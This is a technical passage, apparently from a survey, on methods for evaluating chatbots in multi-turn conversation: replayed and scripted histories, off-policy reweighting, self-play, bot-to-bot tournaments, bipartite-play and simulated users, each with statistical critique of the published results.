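
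The reference model also has to remain available. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tested 15 models between 30 May and 11 June 2026, and ten of them were no longer available by 17 August. *CARE-MH* (2026) had to replace withdrawn models with newer versions when it tried to reproduce earlier results on mental health chatbots. The replacements may score differently, so a different result doesn't show that the original one was wrong.

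New models can also come out during a study. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 chatbots with scripted conversations in September 2026. Six of them came out during the study, which tested them later that month with the same script. With human participants, the study would also have needed new conversations with some of the earlier models, to check whether the participants had changed.

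Slow recruitment makes this worse. Brodeur and colleagues collected about 12 conversations a month, and at that pace 784 conversations would take more than five years. Even their eight-month study used two models. After 50 chats, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because of delays in the system, so their results average over both.

Tan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash for all their chatbots from November 2025 to May 2026 and published the results in October 2026. A month later, a version of Gemini 4 led Arena's leaderboard. In their study, 73.8 per cent of people felt prepared for their appointment after using chatbots given detailed instructions, compared with 57.0 per cent after using chatbots given minimal instructions. A newer model may need less instruction, which would narrow the gap.

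*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* recommends keeping every raw output, recording the date of each measurement and presenting any ranking as a dated document. New judges can use saved conversations to assess a model after its owner has withdrawn it, but nobody can ask the model a new question.

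## Reusing recorded conversations

Once testers have recorded a conversation, they can reuse it to test any number of models at little cost. They can give every model the same history and score only its next reply, or replay the user's messages while each model writes its own replies. A third method is to script in advance what the user will reveal and when. All three make the models' input more equal, but they do so by removing the person who would have reacted to the replies.

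### Scoring only the last reply

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains 273 conversations of up to ten turns, each ending with a user message that is hard to answer well without using the earlier messages. In one, a user who wants a restaurant for dinner mentions a girlfriend's nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes. Every model receives the same history and writes one reply. Another language model then answers a yes-or-no question about that reply, in this case whether any of the recipes contain nuts. These answers matched human raters' judgements about 94 per cent of the time. When the judging model instead read the whole conversation and applied general criteria, agreement was 37 per cent.

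To produce the histories, the researchers had a language model play a user who tries to provoke mistakes from one of six chatbots, and people then edited the conversations. The editing took 74 minutes per conversation, or about 335 hours for the whole set, but testers can reuse the set on any number of models.

The researchers kept a conversation only if at least three of the six chatbots failed it, and they acknowledge that this biases the test against those six. If all six failed half the time, purely by chance, they would fail 62 per cent of the conversations kept, while an equally good chatbot not used in the filtering would fail 50 per cent. The best of the six, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 41.4 per cent. That score is now out of date, but the same bias arises whenever testers select hard examples with the models they want to rank.

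Last-reply scoring gives every model the same conversation up to the reply being scored, but the model has to continue from replies it didn't write. This affects the part of MultiChallenge that tests "self-coherence". In one example, the recorded conversation includes an instruction to register an e-reader after connecting it to Wi-Fi, and the test checks whether the model keeps to this when the user wants to skip to choosing a book. Since the model under test never gave that instruction, the test measures whether its reply is consistent with somebody else's advice.

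The quality of the earlier replies in a recorded conversation can also raise or lower a model's score. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots that play fictional characters. They took five real conversations of more than 20 turns, kept the user's messages, and rewrote the character's earlier replies to make them better or worse. Four models then continued each version. Compared with the original history, the better replies raised the models' average score by about 0.21 points on a five-point scale, and the worse ones lowered it by about 0.13. This effect makes the scores hard to interpret on their own. It changes a ranking only if it is larger for some models than for others, and five conversations are too few to determine whether it is.

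In the test described earlier, rankings hardly changed when Graf and colleagues swapped in a weaker model's replies. But the six models in that test were versions of a single model, and probably respond to a history in much the same way.

*AMemGym* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) found that reusing recorded conversations changed the ranking of memory systems more than the ranking of language models. A simulated user revealed facts about its life that changed over time, and each system then answered multiple-choice questions that required those facts. Each system was tested once after its own conversations and once after reading conversations that GPT-4.1 had held. The order of the eight language models stayed much the same, although Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from third to fifth. Among ten ways of giving one model a memory, nine changed places, and the best one fell to fourth. Some of these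 memory systems had nearly equal scores, so part of the change may be noise. But a system that decides during a conversation what to write down is likely to depend more on how that conversation went.

### Replaying the user's messages

In a replay, each model at least continues from its own replies. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the recorded user messages, r₁ and r₂ the recorded replies, and y₁ and y₂ the new model's replies. The new model draws its third reply from

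- m(· | x₁, r₁, x₂, r₂, x₃) when testers give it the recorded history
- m(· | x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x₃) in a replay.

The user wrote x₂ and x₃ in response to r₁ and r₂, so they may not fit y₁ and y₂, as with the tenant's complaint about a letter that A never wrote. A recording can also help the new model. If the tester replays A's boiler chats to B, B learns about the date and the phone calls without asking and performs as well as A, as it also does in parallel chats.

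Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, counted how often recorded messages stop fitting. Their recordings came from pairs of people, one asking about a passage without seeing it and the other answering from it. When the researchers replayed the questions from 100 conversations to the best system of the time, 23 per cent became invalid:

- In 44 per cent of these, a word such as "it" no longer referred to anything. The recorded questioner had learned the title of a band's first song and asked "How did it fare?", but the system had said it couldn't answer the question about the title.
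- In 39 per cent, the question didn't follow from the conversation, for instance because it mentioned an illness that the system had left out.
- In 17 per cent, the question still made sense but its correct answer had changed.

In 37 per cent of the cases with a lost reference, the system had correctly answered an open question, but its answer differed from the one in the recording.

The researchers also had people hold 1,446 live conversations with four systems. The table compares the proportion of answers that people judged correct with three automatic scores, which measure how many words an answer shares with the recorded one.

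| Method | BERT | GraphFlow | HAM | ExCorD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded history | 63.2 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| Replay | 54.6 | 49.6 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| Replay with repaired questions | 54.5 | 48.2 | 57.3 | 61.9 |
| Live conversations | 82.6 | 81.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |

Replay ranked the systems in the same order as the live conversations, while using the recorded history reversed the order of BERT and GraphFlow. This is weak evidence for replay, because the live scores of those two systems differ by only 1.6 points, less than two standard errors even if every answer was independent. Replay also put ExCorD four points ahead of HAM, although people found them equally good.

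A program repaired questions by finding words that referred to different things in the two histories and replacing them with names. It caught 72 per cent of the invalid questions, but the scores hardly changed. The repair also can't help when the user would have asked an entirely different question.

*Tokengeist* (2026) describes a stricter way to reuse recordings of conversations in which the model also sends commands to software tools. The model writes up to eight versions of each command, and the program keeps the first one that matches the recording. In 16.4 to 20.2 per cent of the model's turns, every version was the wrong type of turn, typically a command where the recorded model had asked the user for a missing detail. The program then added an instruction telling the model which type of turn to write. That is acceptable for tracing which earlier text influenced a reply, as in *Tokengeist*,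 but it would spoil a comparison because it pushes every model towards the recorded model's behaviour.

The edits described earlier, which each changed one reply in a split-task conversation, also relied on replay, but the user's messages came from a conversation with the same model.

### Following a script

A script can avoid these misfits if none of its messages depends on a reply. In Jia and colleagues' scripts, for example, the model's replies affect when the conversation stops but not which message comes next. Every model therefore gets the same requests in the same order, and the researchers can keep extending the script for models that do well.

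A script works best for testing whether a model can keep track of changing instructions. It is less suitable for testing how a model finds out what someone needs. A scripted tenant would mention the phone calls in the third message whether or not the model had asked, so asking about them would make no difference. The tenant also couldn't object to a false statement in the letter or take up a useful suggestion.

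### A direct comparison

In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared all three methods with a simulated user who reacts to the model. Their test has 490 scenarios in which the user's situation changes gradually. In one, the owner of a small bakery plans a partnership with a coffee shop, then adds daily deliveries at 6 a.m., a staffed counter, catering and an online store, and finally asks for a rollout plan. To pass, the model has to recognise that the bakery's two part-time employees can't do all this. A language model extracts the relevant evidence from the final reply, and fixed rules turn it into a pass or a fail.

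After each reply, a language model records what the chatbot asked, missed or got wrong. Fixed rules then determine what the simulated user should do next, such as correct a mistake or supply a fact, and a language model words the message. The simulated user therefore responds to what the chatbot wrote, though this doesn't establish how closely it resembles a person. The researchers ran the same 200 cases with each method.

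| Method | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last reply only | 65 | 32.5% |
| Replay | 70 | 35.0% |
| Reacting simulated user | 73 | 36.5% |
| Fixed script | 87 | 43.5% |

The first three results are too close to rank. If they came from independent samples, the margin of error on the difference between any two would be more than nine percentage points either way. Comparing the methods case by case is more precise, but the script's lead of 14 cases over the reacting user would be statistically significant only if the two methods gave different results on no more than 51 of the 200 cases.

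If the lead is real, it is probably because the script's templates stated every fact plainly, whereas the reacting user sometimes paraphrased facts, left them out or brought them up later. The higher pass rate therefore suggests that the scripted test was easier, not more accurate.

Chen, Li and colleagues also tried a half-scripted user, with each action fixed beforehand and a language model choosing the words. They checked 40 conversations by hand to see whether the user had disclosed the important facts, avoided giving away the answer and made the intended final request. Only 14 passed, compared with 35 for the reacting user. In one failure, the user had to pick a children's camp and correctly said that only one met the requirements, but then switched to a different camp in the last turn because that was the planned action.

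### Borrowing another model's recording

Pass rates can stay similar even when many individual verdicts change. To look for such changes, Chen, Li and colleagues took scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed with the reacting user. They gave the failing model either the user messages or the complete history from the passing model's conversation, and counted how often its verdict changed. They also did the reverse, giving recordings from failing models to models that had passed.

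| Recording | Replay | Last reply only |
|---|---|---|
| From a model that passed, given to one that had failed | 45.8% | 62.5% |
| From a model that failed, given to one that had passed | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| From the same model | 3.6% | 0% |

A recording clearly isn't neutral between models, but the way the researchers selected the pairs makes the effect look larger than it would be in an ordinary test, because the percentages apply only to scenarios on which two models disagree. Suppose that A passes 40 of 100 scenarios and B passes 30, including 20 that both pass. A alone passes 20 and B alone passes 10, so they disagree on 30. If the tester replays A's recordings to B, and the other 70 results stay the same, B gains about nine passes (45.8 per cent of 20) and loses about five (54.2 per cent of 10). About 15 of B's 100 verdicts change, far fewer than half.

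This would still distort the comparison, because B's score rises from 30 to about 34 and A's lead shrinks from ten points to about six. If the tester replays B's recordings to A instead, the lead shrinks to about four. In this example, the two models look more alike whichever one's recordings the tester reuses.

Selecting scenarios where the two models received opposite verdicts also lets chance affect the results, because any change in the second model's verdict counts as a move towards the first model's. In the extreme case where every model has a 35 per cent chance of passing every scenario, regardless of what the user writes, a new attempt would turn 35 per cent of the selected failures into passes and 65 per cent of the selected passes into failures, even though the recording had no influence.

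Real verdicts are more stable than that, since they almost never changed when a model received its own recording. But this control keeps the user's messages the same, so it doesn't show how often a model's verdict would change in a fresh conversation with the reacting user. A better control would give the model a recording of another of its own attempts that ended with the opposite verdict. Comparing the result with the figures in the table would show how much the verdict depends on whose recording is used.

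The number of pairs was probably small too. If all four results from borrowed recordings came from the same number of pairs, the smallest number that fits the percentages is 48. With 48 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the four results can be distinguished from the control but not from one another.

### Reweighting logged conversations

Off-policy evaluation, a technique from reinforcement learning, uses old conversations unaltered. The tester takes chats that people held with model A and gives more weight to those in which model B would have been more likely than A to write the same replies. The users' reactions are real, and each one fits the reply before it.

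The probability of a complete chat is the product of the probabilities of all its messages. Users respond to the same history in the same way whichever model wrote it, so their part of the product cancels when the tester divides B's probability by A's. For a chat with T replies, the weight is

w = ∏ m_B(yₜ | Hₜ, xₜ) / m_A(yₜ | Hₜ, xₜ), for t = 1 to T

where Hₜ is the history before the user's message xₜ. The expected score of B is then an average over chats with A:

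V(B) = E_A[w · S(H)]

In the earlier boiler example, A begins with questions in 90 per cent of chats and B in 10 per cent, and both begin with a letter in the rest. Chats that begin with questions score 7 on average, and those that begin with a letter score 6. A's chats are therefore weighted by 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, if they begin with questions and by 0.9/0.1, or 9, if they begin with a letter. The estimate for B is 0.9 × 1/9 × 7 + 0.1 × 9 × 6 = 6.1. B would score the same with real tenants (0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 6), but the tester gets this estimate without running any chats with B. If A never began with a letter, the tester could not use its chats to estimate how B scores when it does.

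The method becomes unreliable in longer chats because the ratios multiply. Suppose a model either asks or answers at every turn, and A asks 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. Each reply then multiplies the chat's weight, w, by 2/3 if it asks or by 1.5 if it answers. An estimate from n logged chats with A is about as precise as one from n/E[w²] chats with B, and every turn multiplies E[w²] by 0.6 × (2/3)² + 0.4 × 1.5², or about 1.17.

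| Replies per chat | Largest possible weight | What 1,000 logged chats are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 857 real chats |
| 5 | 7.6 | 463 |
| 10 | 58 | 214 |
| 20 | 3,325 | 46 |

The problem is much worse for actual replies, because the probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token multiplied E[w²] by only 1.01, a chat with ten replies of 100 tokens each would multiply it by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. The tester would then need about 21,000 logged chats to learn as much as from one real chat with B.

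### Learning the weights

Jiang and colleagues tried to avoid multiplying these ratios with a method called ENIGMA. It estimates a single ratio, ζ, for each history and reply: how often they would occur in chats with the new chatbot, divided by how often they occur in the recordings. A language model called RoBERTa reads the conversation and estimates ζ. During training, the new chatbot writes its own reply at each point in the recorded conversations, and the program adjusts the weights until the recordings, taken together, resemble conversations with the new chatbot. The estimated score is the weighted average

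Σ ζᵢSᵢ / Σ ζᵢ

where Sᵢ is the score that a person gave to recorded chat i. The tester doesn't need to know the reply probabilities of the chatbots in the recordings, which is useful when those chatbots are old or belong to someone else.

ENIGMA doesn't remove the underlying difficulty, however. The history contains the whole conversation, so if all the recordings come from one chatbot, the exact value of ζ for a finished chat is the same product as before. RoBERTa makes the estimates steadier by treating similarly worded conversations alike, but this can hide differences that matter. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that no off-policy method can be accurate when the recordings differ too much from the new chatbot's conversations.

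In one of their experiments, 20 people each had five chats with each of 24 flight-booking chatbots. The researchers then estimated each chatbot's scores from the recordings of the other 23. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.96 with the scores people had given, or 0.89 among the better chatbots alone. The correlations were high in large part because the researchers had trained the chatbots on different amounts of the same data so that the recordings would be similar.

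For 29 small-talk chatbots, the average correlation across ten measures of quality was 0.97. It fell to 0.73 when the researchers used a tenth of the recordings, and to 0.65 when they left out recordings from the chatbots most similar to the one being tested. A developer with recordings from several earlier versions of a chatbot may therefore get a useful estimate for the next version, but a tester comparing models from different companies will usually lack recordings from similar enough models.

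## Letting chatbots talk to themselves and to each other

A chatbot can replace the human partner in a test conversation and, unlike a recording, react to a new model's replies. The partner can be a copy of the same model (self-play) or a different model (bot-to-bot chat). Testers can produce thousands of conversations this way.

These tests measure something slightly different from a test with people. Let V(m, q) be model m's expected score when q writes the other party's messages, and let u stand for the human partners. A test with people compares V(A, u) with V(B, u), so both models face the same people on average. Self-play compares V(A, A) with V(B, B), so the partner changes along with the model. In a tournament, A's score is the average of V(A, q) over its rivals. B's rivals are a slightly different group, because B talks to A but not to itself.

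### Self-play scored by a formula

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used self-play to predict how people would rate their twelve chatbots. Each chatbot had 100 ten-turn conversations with itself, receiving its last reply as the next message. In one conversation, a chatbot wrote "i can't wait to see what i can do" and then answered "that's a good idea".

A program measured features of each conversation, such as its emotional tone, the similarity in meaning between neighbouring messages, the number of questions and the length of the replies. A formula turned these features into a predicted rating:

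predicted rating = λ₀ + λ₁M₁ + λ₂M₂ + …

Each M is a feature and each λ is a weight. The researchers chose the weights that best predicted people's ratings of live chats. To predict the ratings of each chatbot, they used weights fitted only to the ratings of the other eleven. The formula's predictions correlated with people's ratings at more than 0.7 for quality and more than 0.8 for empathy. Earlier automatic measures had correlations below 0.5.

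However, half the chatbots had learned from film dialogue and half from Reddit, and people clearly preferred the Reddit ones. A formula that gave every Reddit chatbot a 1 and every film chatbot a 0 would have correlated with the average quality ratings at 0.83. The result therefore doesn't show that self-play can rank chatbots trained on the same text. Also, with only twelve chatbots, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.21 to 0.91.

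Ghandeharioun and colleagues intended the formula for judging finished chatbots. For developers who want to train a chatbot to raise its score, the researchers advise calculating the score from its conversations with an outside partner or a fixed copy of itself.

### People as judges of self-play

A tester can also replace people as conversation partners but keep them as judges. Li, Weston and Roller had judges compare seven small-talk chatbots twice, first in conversations with people and then in self-play. The ranking was the same both times, except that a chatbot from the company Hugging Face fell from fourth place to last. The table shows how often judges found the Hugging Face chatbot more engaging than each of the others.

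| Hugging Face's chatbot against | With human partners | In self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition-controlled model | 54% | 42% |
| KVMemNN | 55% | 26% |
| Inquisitive model | 51% | 25% |
| Interesting model | 45% | 19% |
| Lost in Conversation | 46% | 19% |
| Polyencoder | 43% | 18% |

Hugging Face's chatbot wrote increasingly unnatural messages when it talked to itself, but not when it talked to people. A partner with the same weakness can make a small fault worse at every turn, whereas a person may change the subject.

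Self-play also produced clearer results. Comparing self-play conversations showed a significant difference for all nine pairs of chatbots, while comparing their conversations with people had shown one for only three. The clearer results aren't necessarily more accurate, however. Hugging Face's chatbot narrowly beat KVMemNN with human partners but lost heavily to it in self-play.

Another risk is that a chatbot playing both sides will recite conversations from its training data. Li, Weston and Roller found little sign of this. Fewer than 1 per cent of Polyencoder's pairs of messages came directly from the training data. The highest share was about 10 per cent, for a chatbot that opened nearly every conversation with the same greeting.

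The first message matters too. Bao, He and colleagues (2020), in *PLATO-2*, started each self-play conversation with one of 200 set questions, because two sides that start with "Hi!" tend to exchange greetings and cover only shallow topics. Crowd workers then scored 50 conversations per chatbot from 0 to 2, focusing on only one of the two speakers.

The largest version of PLATO-2, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, averaged 1.84 for engagingness and BlenderBot averaged 1.82, a difference of one point in total over 50 conversations. The gap was wider on whether the speaker seemed human, where PLATO-2 averaged 1.74 and BlenderBot 1.54.

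### Finding the bot

In *Spot The Bot*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2020) paired different chatbots with each other. They mixed these conversations with conversations between two people and asked crowd workers to label each speaker "human", "bot" or "unsure". When two chatbots talked, the one with the more human label won, and "unsure" ranked above "bot". Each pair of chatbots had 45 conversations, all starting from the opening of a conversation between people.

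Workers saw only the first few exchanges of a conversation, usually two, three or five, where an exchange is one message from each side. Different workers saw different lengths, so the researchers could estimate how long each chatbot passed as human. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live after a treatment.

If a worker labels a speaker "bot" after three exchanges, the speaker became recognizable as a bot somewhere in those three, but the exact point is unknown. If a worker still chooses "human" or "unsure" after five exchanges, the chatbot has gone undetected for at least five. From many such labels, the method estimates the probability that a chatbot is still undetected after a given number of exchanges. These estimates ranked the chatbots almost exactly as the win rates did. Chatbots generally went undetected for longer when their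 replies made sense, but how specific the replies were mostly made no difference.

The chatbots included Hugging Face's model and KVMemNN, which had both taken part in ConvAI2, a 2018 chatbot contest. KVMemNN won 77 per cent of their decided comparisons, and had won 74 per cent when Li, Weston and Roller's judges compared self-play conversations. Neither test used human partners. People who had chatted with both chatbots in the contest, however, rated Hugging Face's model higher. That model may cope better with messages from people than with messages from chatbots, but the tests used different questions, so this isn't conclusive.

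Deriu and colleagues estimate that comparing five chatbots takes 160 minutes of human time with their method and 20,000 minutes with human partners. Both figures seem to be wrong. They assume 100 four-minute chats with human partners for each chatbot, which is 2,000 minutes for five chatbots. For their own method, they count 40 labelling tasks per pair of chatbots. But in two of their three experiments, a stable ranking took more than 40 conversations per pair, and two workers labelled each conversation at each of three lengths, so each pair needed at least 240 tasks. At 24 seconds each, these take 96 minutes per pair, or 960 minutes for the ten pairs. With these corrections, the method saves about half the time rather than the 99 per cent implied by the original estimates.

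### A tournament without people

*ChatMatch* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022) also replaced the judges with a program. Seven chatbots played a tournament in which each pair had two 200-message conversations, one started by each chatbot, for a total of 42. The program compared the two chatbots on seven qualities, such as how often they repeated or contradicted themselves, and gave a point for each quality to the one that did better. TrueSkill, the rating system used in FFAEval, turned the results into a ranking. The tournament took less than three minutes.

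For comparison, four people chatted with all seven chatbots and ranked them. The researchers also applied the program's seven measures to those chats and to self-play.

| Conversations | Agreement with people's ranking | Contradictions found | Exchanges per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two chatbots | 0.81 | 7.10 | 100 |
| With a person | 0.29 | 4.59 | 21 |
| Self-play | 0.24 | 0.14 | 100 |

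Kendall's correlation measures agreement. Seven chatbots form 21 pairs, so 0.81 means that the tournament put two pairs in the wrong order, while self-play got eight wrong. The program looked for contradictions by checking whether a repeated question got a different answer. It found almost none in self-play, where both sides came from the same model and tended to stay on one subject.

The human chats were much shorter, and people often changed the subject to finish sooner, which left the program little to measure. The seven measures also suited conversations between chatbots. The low figure for human chats therefore doesn't mean that talking to people reveals less.

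The figure of 0.81 is also too optimistic, because the researchers chose the settings that agreed best with people's ranking of the same seven chatbots and had no separate set of chatbots to check them on. When the tournament conversations started with a greeting instead of a question, agreement fell to 0.62, or four pairs in the wrong order. It also fell to 0.62 when they replaced TrueSkill with an ordinary points table.

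The researchers repeated the tournament for all 35 possible groups of four chatbots. Average agreement was 0.73, but it was 0.55 or lower in six groups and zero in one of them. The method had the most trouble with chatbots of similar quality, for which people's rankings also tended to differ.

ChatMatch did worse when other researchers, Ma and colleagues, applied it to the five English chatbots in their FFAEval study. Its correlation with the reference scores from human chats was −38.4 per cent. With only five chatbots, the confidence interval runs from about −95 to 75 per cent, so ChatMatch may not be as bad as this suggests. But the result doesn't support the high agreement found in the original study.

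Yang and colleagues also noticed that chatbots tended to steer conversations towards subjects they handled well, such as basic personal information. Cleverbot may have done the same with people in Google's test. With no person to change the subject, two chatbots can stay on easy topics for most of a 200-message conversation.

### Choosing the rivals

In a tournament, a chatbot's score depends on who else takes part. Suppose chatbot C scores 6 with most partners but 4 with close relatives, because C and its relatives repeat each other, while D scores 5 with everyone. If the other two entrants are unrelated to C, C averages 6 and D averages 5. If they are relatives of C, C's average falls to (6 + 4 + 4)/3, or about 4.7, which is below D's.

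Sato, Kishinami and colleagues (2022), in *Bipartite-play Dialogue Collection for Practical Automatic Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, showed that choosing which chatbots enter a tournament can change how they rank against each other. They tried to lower the rank of two chatbots, BlenderBot and DialoGPT, using ten rivals against each. Each rigged tournament had four entrants: the target, two other sizes of the same chatbot, and one rival. In the original tournament of eleven chatbots, the rival had ranked below the target in 13 of these 20 cases. In the rigged tournaments, it moved ahead in four of the 13, and no rival that had been ahead fell behind.

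This can also happen by accident. If a developer enters three versions of a new chatbot and one competitor, each new version has two very similar chatbots as partners, which may make the competitor look better than it is.

Sato and colleagues' remedy is bipartite-play, in which every chatbot under test talks to the same fixed set of outside chatbots and never to another chatbot under test. Each chatbot's score is the average of V(m, q) over these partners. Researchers who use the same partners and scoring can compare results without access to each other's chatbots.

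To compare bipartite-play with the alternatives, the researchers tested 11 chatbots, using 24 others as outside partners. Each conversation began with two messages from a human dialogue. For each method, they collected enough conversations for the chatbot ranking to become stable, then compared that ranking with people's ranking of overall quality.

| Method | Pairings | Conversations per pairing | Total conversations | Correlation with people |
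|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 11 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 0.77 |
| Tournament | 110 | 600 | 66,000 | 0.85 |
| Bipartite-play | 264 | 600 | 158,400 | 0.85 |

The tournament has 110 pairings because each of the 11 chatbots is tested against the ten others, and the researchers collected two separate sets of conversations for any two chatbots, one with each as the chatbot under test. Bipartite-play needed more than 14 times as many conversations as self-play. Adding a twelfth chatbot would take 14,400 new conversations with bipartite-play and 13,200 with the tournament, but the tournament would also require access to all 11 existing chatbots.

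With only 11 chatbots, the advantage over self-play is uncertain. The approximate confidence intervals for the correlations are 0.32 to 0.94 for self-play and 0.51 to 0.96 for the other two methods. The scoring also affects all three correlations. A large version of BlenderBot judged each reply by estimating how likely a critical response was to follow it, and a smaller BlenderBot was one of the chatbots under test. The researchers had tried several scoring methods on the same human ratings they later used as the reference, and kept one that agreed fairly well with those ratings.

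A fixed list prevents a tester from choosing new partners to suit a result, but somebody still has to choose the list. The 24 partners included both BlenderBot relatives from the rigging experiment. Their effect was probably small, because they were two partners out of 24 instead of two out of three. A list with many relatives of one chatbot would put that chatbot at a disadvantage in every study that used the list.

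### Whose mistake is it?

Two conversations from the same study show how much a chatbot's partner can matter. Both start with the same two messages, after which the chatbot under test says it is a sales manager at a trading company. With a good partner, it goes on to talk sensibly about meeting people and playing chess.

The other partner was a small version of DialoGPT that kept asking where the chatbot worked and lived. This time the chatbot answered with a marketing department, then a small company in the Midwest, and then Los Angeles. It was responsible for these contradictions, but it was answering repetitive questions that few people would ask. It scored 3.81 in this conversation and 4.00 in the other.

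Sato and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since varied partners reveal more about a chatbot. That is reasonable for testing how a chatbot copes with confusing messages. It is a problem for predicting how people would rate the chatbot, because the average gives a lot of weight to messages that people seldom write. The ranking of two models could even reverse if one handled poor partners better and the other handled people better.

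### Inserting questions

A tester can insert questions designed to expose a chatbot's weaknesses, rather than rely on its partner to expose them. *Addressing Inquiries about History* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does this to test whether chatbots contradict themselves. While two chatbots talk, a program looks for names, places, dates and similar details in the messages of the one being tested. If that chatbot writes "I would love to visit New York next year", the program might ask "Where would you like to visit next year?" This exchange stays out of the main conversation, so it can't change what follows. People or another program then check whether the answer contradicts the original message.

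Human annotators found an average of 1.69 contradictions per conversation with this method, compared with 0.50 in ordinary chats between people and the same four chatbots. They needed 24 seconds to check one of these conversations, while an ordinary chat took about four minutes to hold and another minute to check.

| Chatbot | Questions per conversation | Share of answers marked as contradictions by the program |
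|---|---|---|
| PLATO-2 | 5.42 | 25.5% |
| DialoGPT | 2.13 | 32.6% |
| DialoFlow | 4.37 | 35.9% |
| BlenderBot | 6.37 | 42.8% |

The share of contradictory answers is a fairer measure than the number of contradictions per conversation, because the program asks more questions of chatbots that make more statements it can ask about. DialoGPT would rank first on contradictions per conversation, with about 0.7 compared with 1.4 for PLATO-2, but mainly because it gives fewer details.

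The program, the annotators and three experts all ranked the four chatbots in the same order. This is encouraging, although a random ranking would match the experts' one time in 24. The program was unreliable on individual answers, where its scores had a correlation of only 0.436 with the annotators' verdicts, but its errors seem to have largely evened out over many conversations.

The experts had also tried to make the chatbots contradict themselves, by asking them again about their earlier statements. So the experts' agreement with the program shows that it can replace an expert who is looking for contradictions, but not how often ordinary users would encounter contradictions or how much they would mind.

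### When people replace the second chatbot

Testers can use inserted questions to check what a chatbot wrote, but not whether it helped anyone. If a tester starts self-play with the tenant's request for a letter, one copy of the model may ask when the boiler broke. The other copy has no real breakdown to report, so it has to make up a date or change the subject. The date makes no difference, because there is no landlord and nobody will send the letter. If the model has learned a wrong rule about repairs, both copies share it, so one probably won't object when the other applies it.

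A few studies have checked whether improvements found in this way also appear with people. Sanders, Schwartz and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Proper Evaluation of Automated Conversational Systems*, tested a chatbot that asks for donations to charity. One version considered two possible replies, simulated how the conversation might continue after each, and chose the more promising one. In self-play, this version had produced friendlier conversations and a greater apparent willingness to donate.

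The researchers then had 30 students talk to one version or the other, and analysed the answers of 14 in each group. Students found the planning version friendlier, which matched the self-play result, but they were less willing to use it again (p = 0.015). Their desire to donate did not differ significantly between the two versions.

With groups this small, the study could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation, so it may have missed a real effect on donations. The researchers also tested 19 questions separately, and we would expect about one to reach significance by chance. The planning version took 5 to 10 seconds longer per reply, which alone could have put students off. Both versions drew complaints from some students that the chatbot pushed too hard for a donation.

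Sanders and colleagues point to a clearer reversal in an earlier negotiation study by Lewis and colleagues. Chatbots trained to pursue their goals bargained harder, and people walked away from them without a deal more often than from the basic version. When the trained chatbots negotiated with the basic version, they reached more deals than two basic chatbots did. A chatbot can apparently keep negotiating when a person would lose patience.

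*Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) used a game in which one player asks a chatbot about a hidden picture and then tries to identify it. A version of the chatbot that had practised with another AI did better than its predecessor when an AI asked the questions, but the two versions did not differ significantly when people asked them. The practice may have taught the two AIs to work well with each other without making the answers more useful to a person.

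### How current models drift

Today's models write far better than the chatbots in most of these studies, but conversations between them can still drift away from what a user would discuss. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, published in 2025, describes conversations between two copies of a model given little or no instruction about what to discuss. In 90 to 100 per cent of them, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. By 30 turns, most had moved on to themes such as cosmic unity, and some ended in emoji or blank messages. A judge comparing two models on such conversations would learn little about how either answers ordinary requests.

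Giving each model a role and a task narrows the subject, but models don't always stay in their roles. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied more than 2,500 conversations between models with different roles, mostly in commercial transactions. In up to 70 per cent of conversations, depending on the model and the task, a model dropped its role and began to mirror its partner, as when a buyer starts to write like the seller. The rate was still 32.8 per cent for advanced reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply, and more reasoning didn't lower it.

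The problem appeared in longer conversations, starting at about seven turns. A short test may therefore end before the problem appears, while a ChatMatch conversation of 200 messages leaves ample time for it. The problem can also distort a ranking, because its rate varies between models. A model that serves people well may score badly because it loses its role when it talks to another model.

Shekkizhar and colleagues reduced the rate to 9 per cent by having the models give structured responses at certain points. This is useful for companies whose models have to interact with each other, but in a comparison of chatbots it would mean testing them in a format their users may never see.

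## Language models playing the user

A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a person with a goal, such as writing a letter or getting a refund. The goal gives the conversation a purpose that two chatbots simply talking to each other would lack, and the tester can check at the end whether the model under test achieved that goal.

### How a simulated user works

Early simulated users were programs made of rules. As *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes them, each had a goal and an agenda of pending actions, which determined its next message. Testers now usually take an ordinary language model and give it written instructions. For the tenant with the broken boiler, these might include:

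- a goal, which is a letter that will make the landlord repair the boiler
- facts to reveal, such as the two ignored phone calls, and a date to give only if asked
- a style, such as short and impatient messages
- a rule for stopping, for example when the letter is ready to send or after ten messages.

The model under test does not receive any of these instructions. A program passes messages back and forth until the simulated user stops or the conversation reaches its limit. In the notation used earlier, the simulated user draws each message from û(· | I, S, H), where I is the information in its instructions, S is its style and H is the dialogue history. Dou and colleagues stress that the two sides must have different information, because a model given all the information at the start could do the task without a conversation.

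Written instructions alone may not keep a simulated user on track. Chen, Li and colleagues tried one that received the whole scenario and chose what to mention. It often ended the task too early or let side issues displace the final request, which is one reason TurnFlow uses fixed rules to choose each action.

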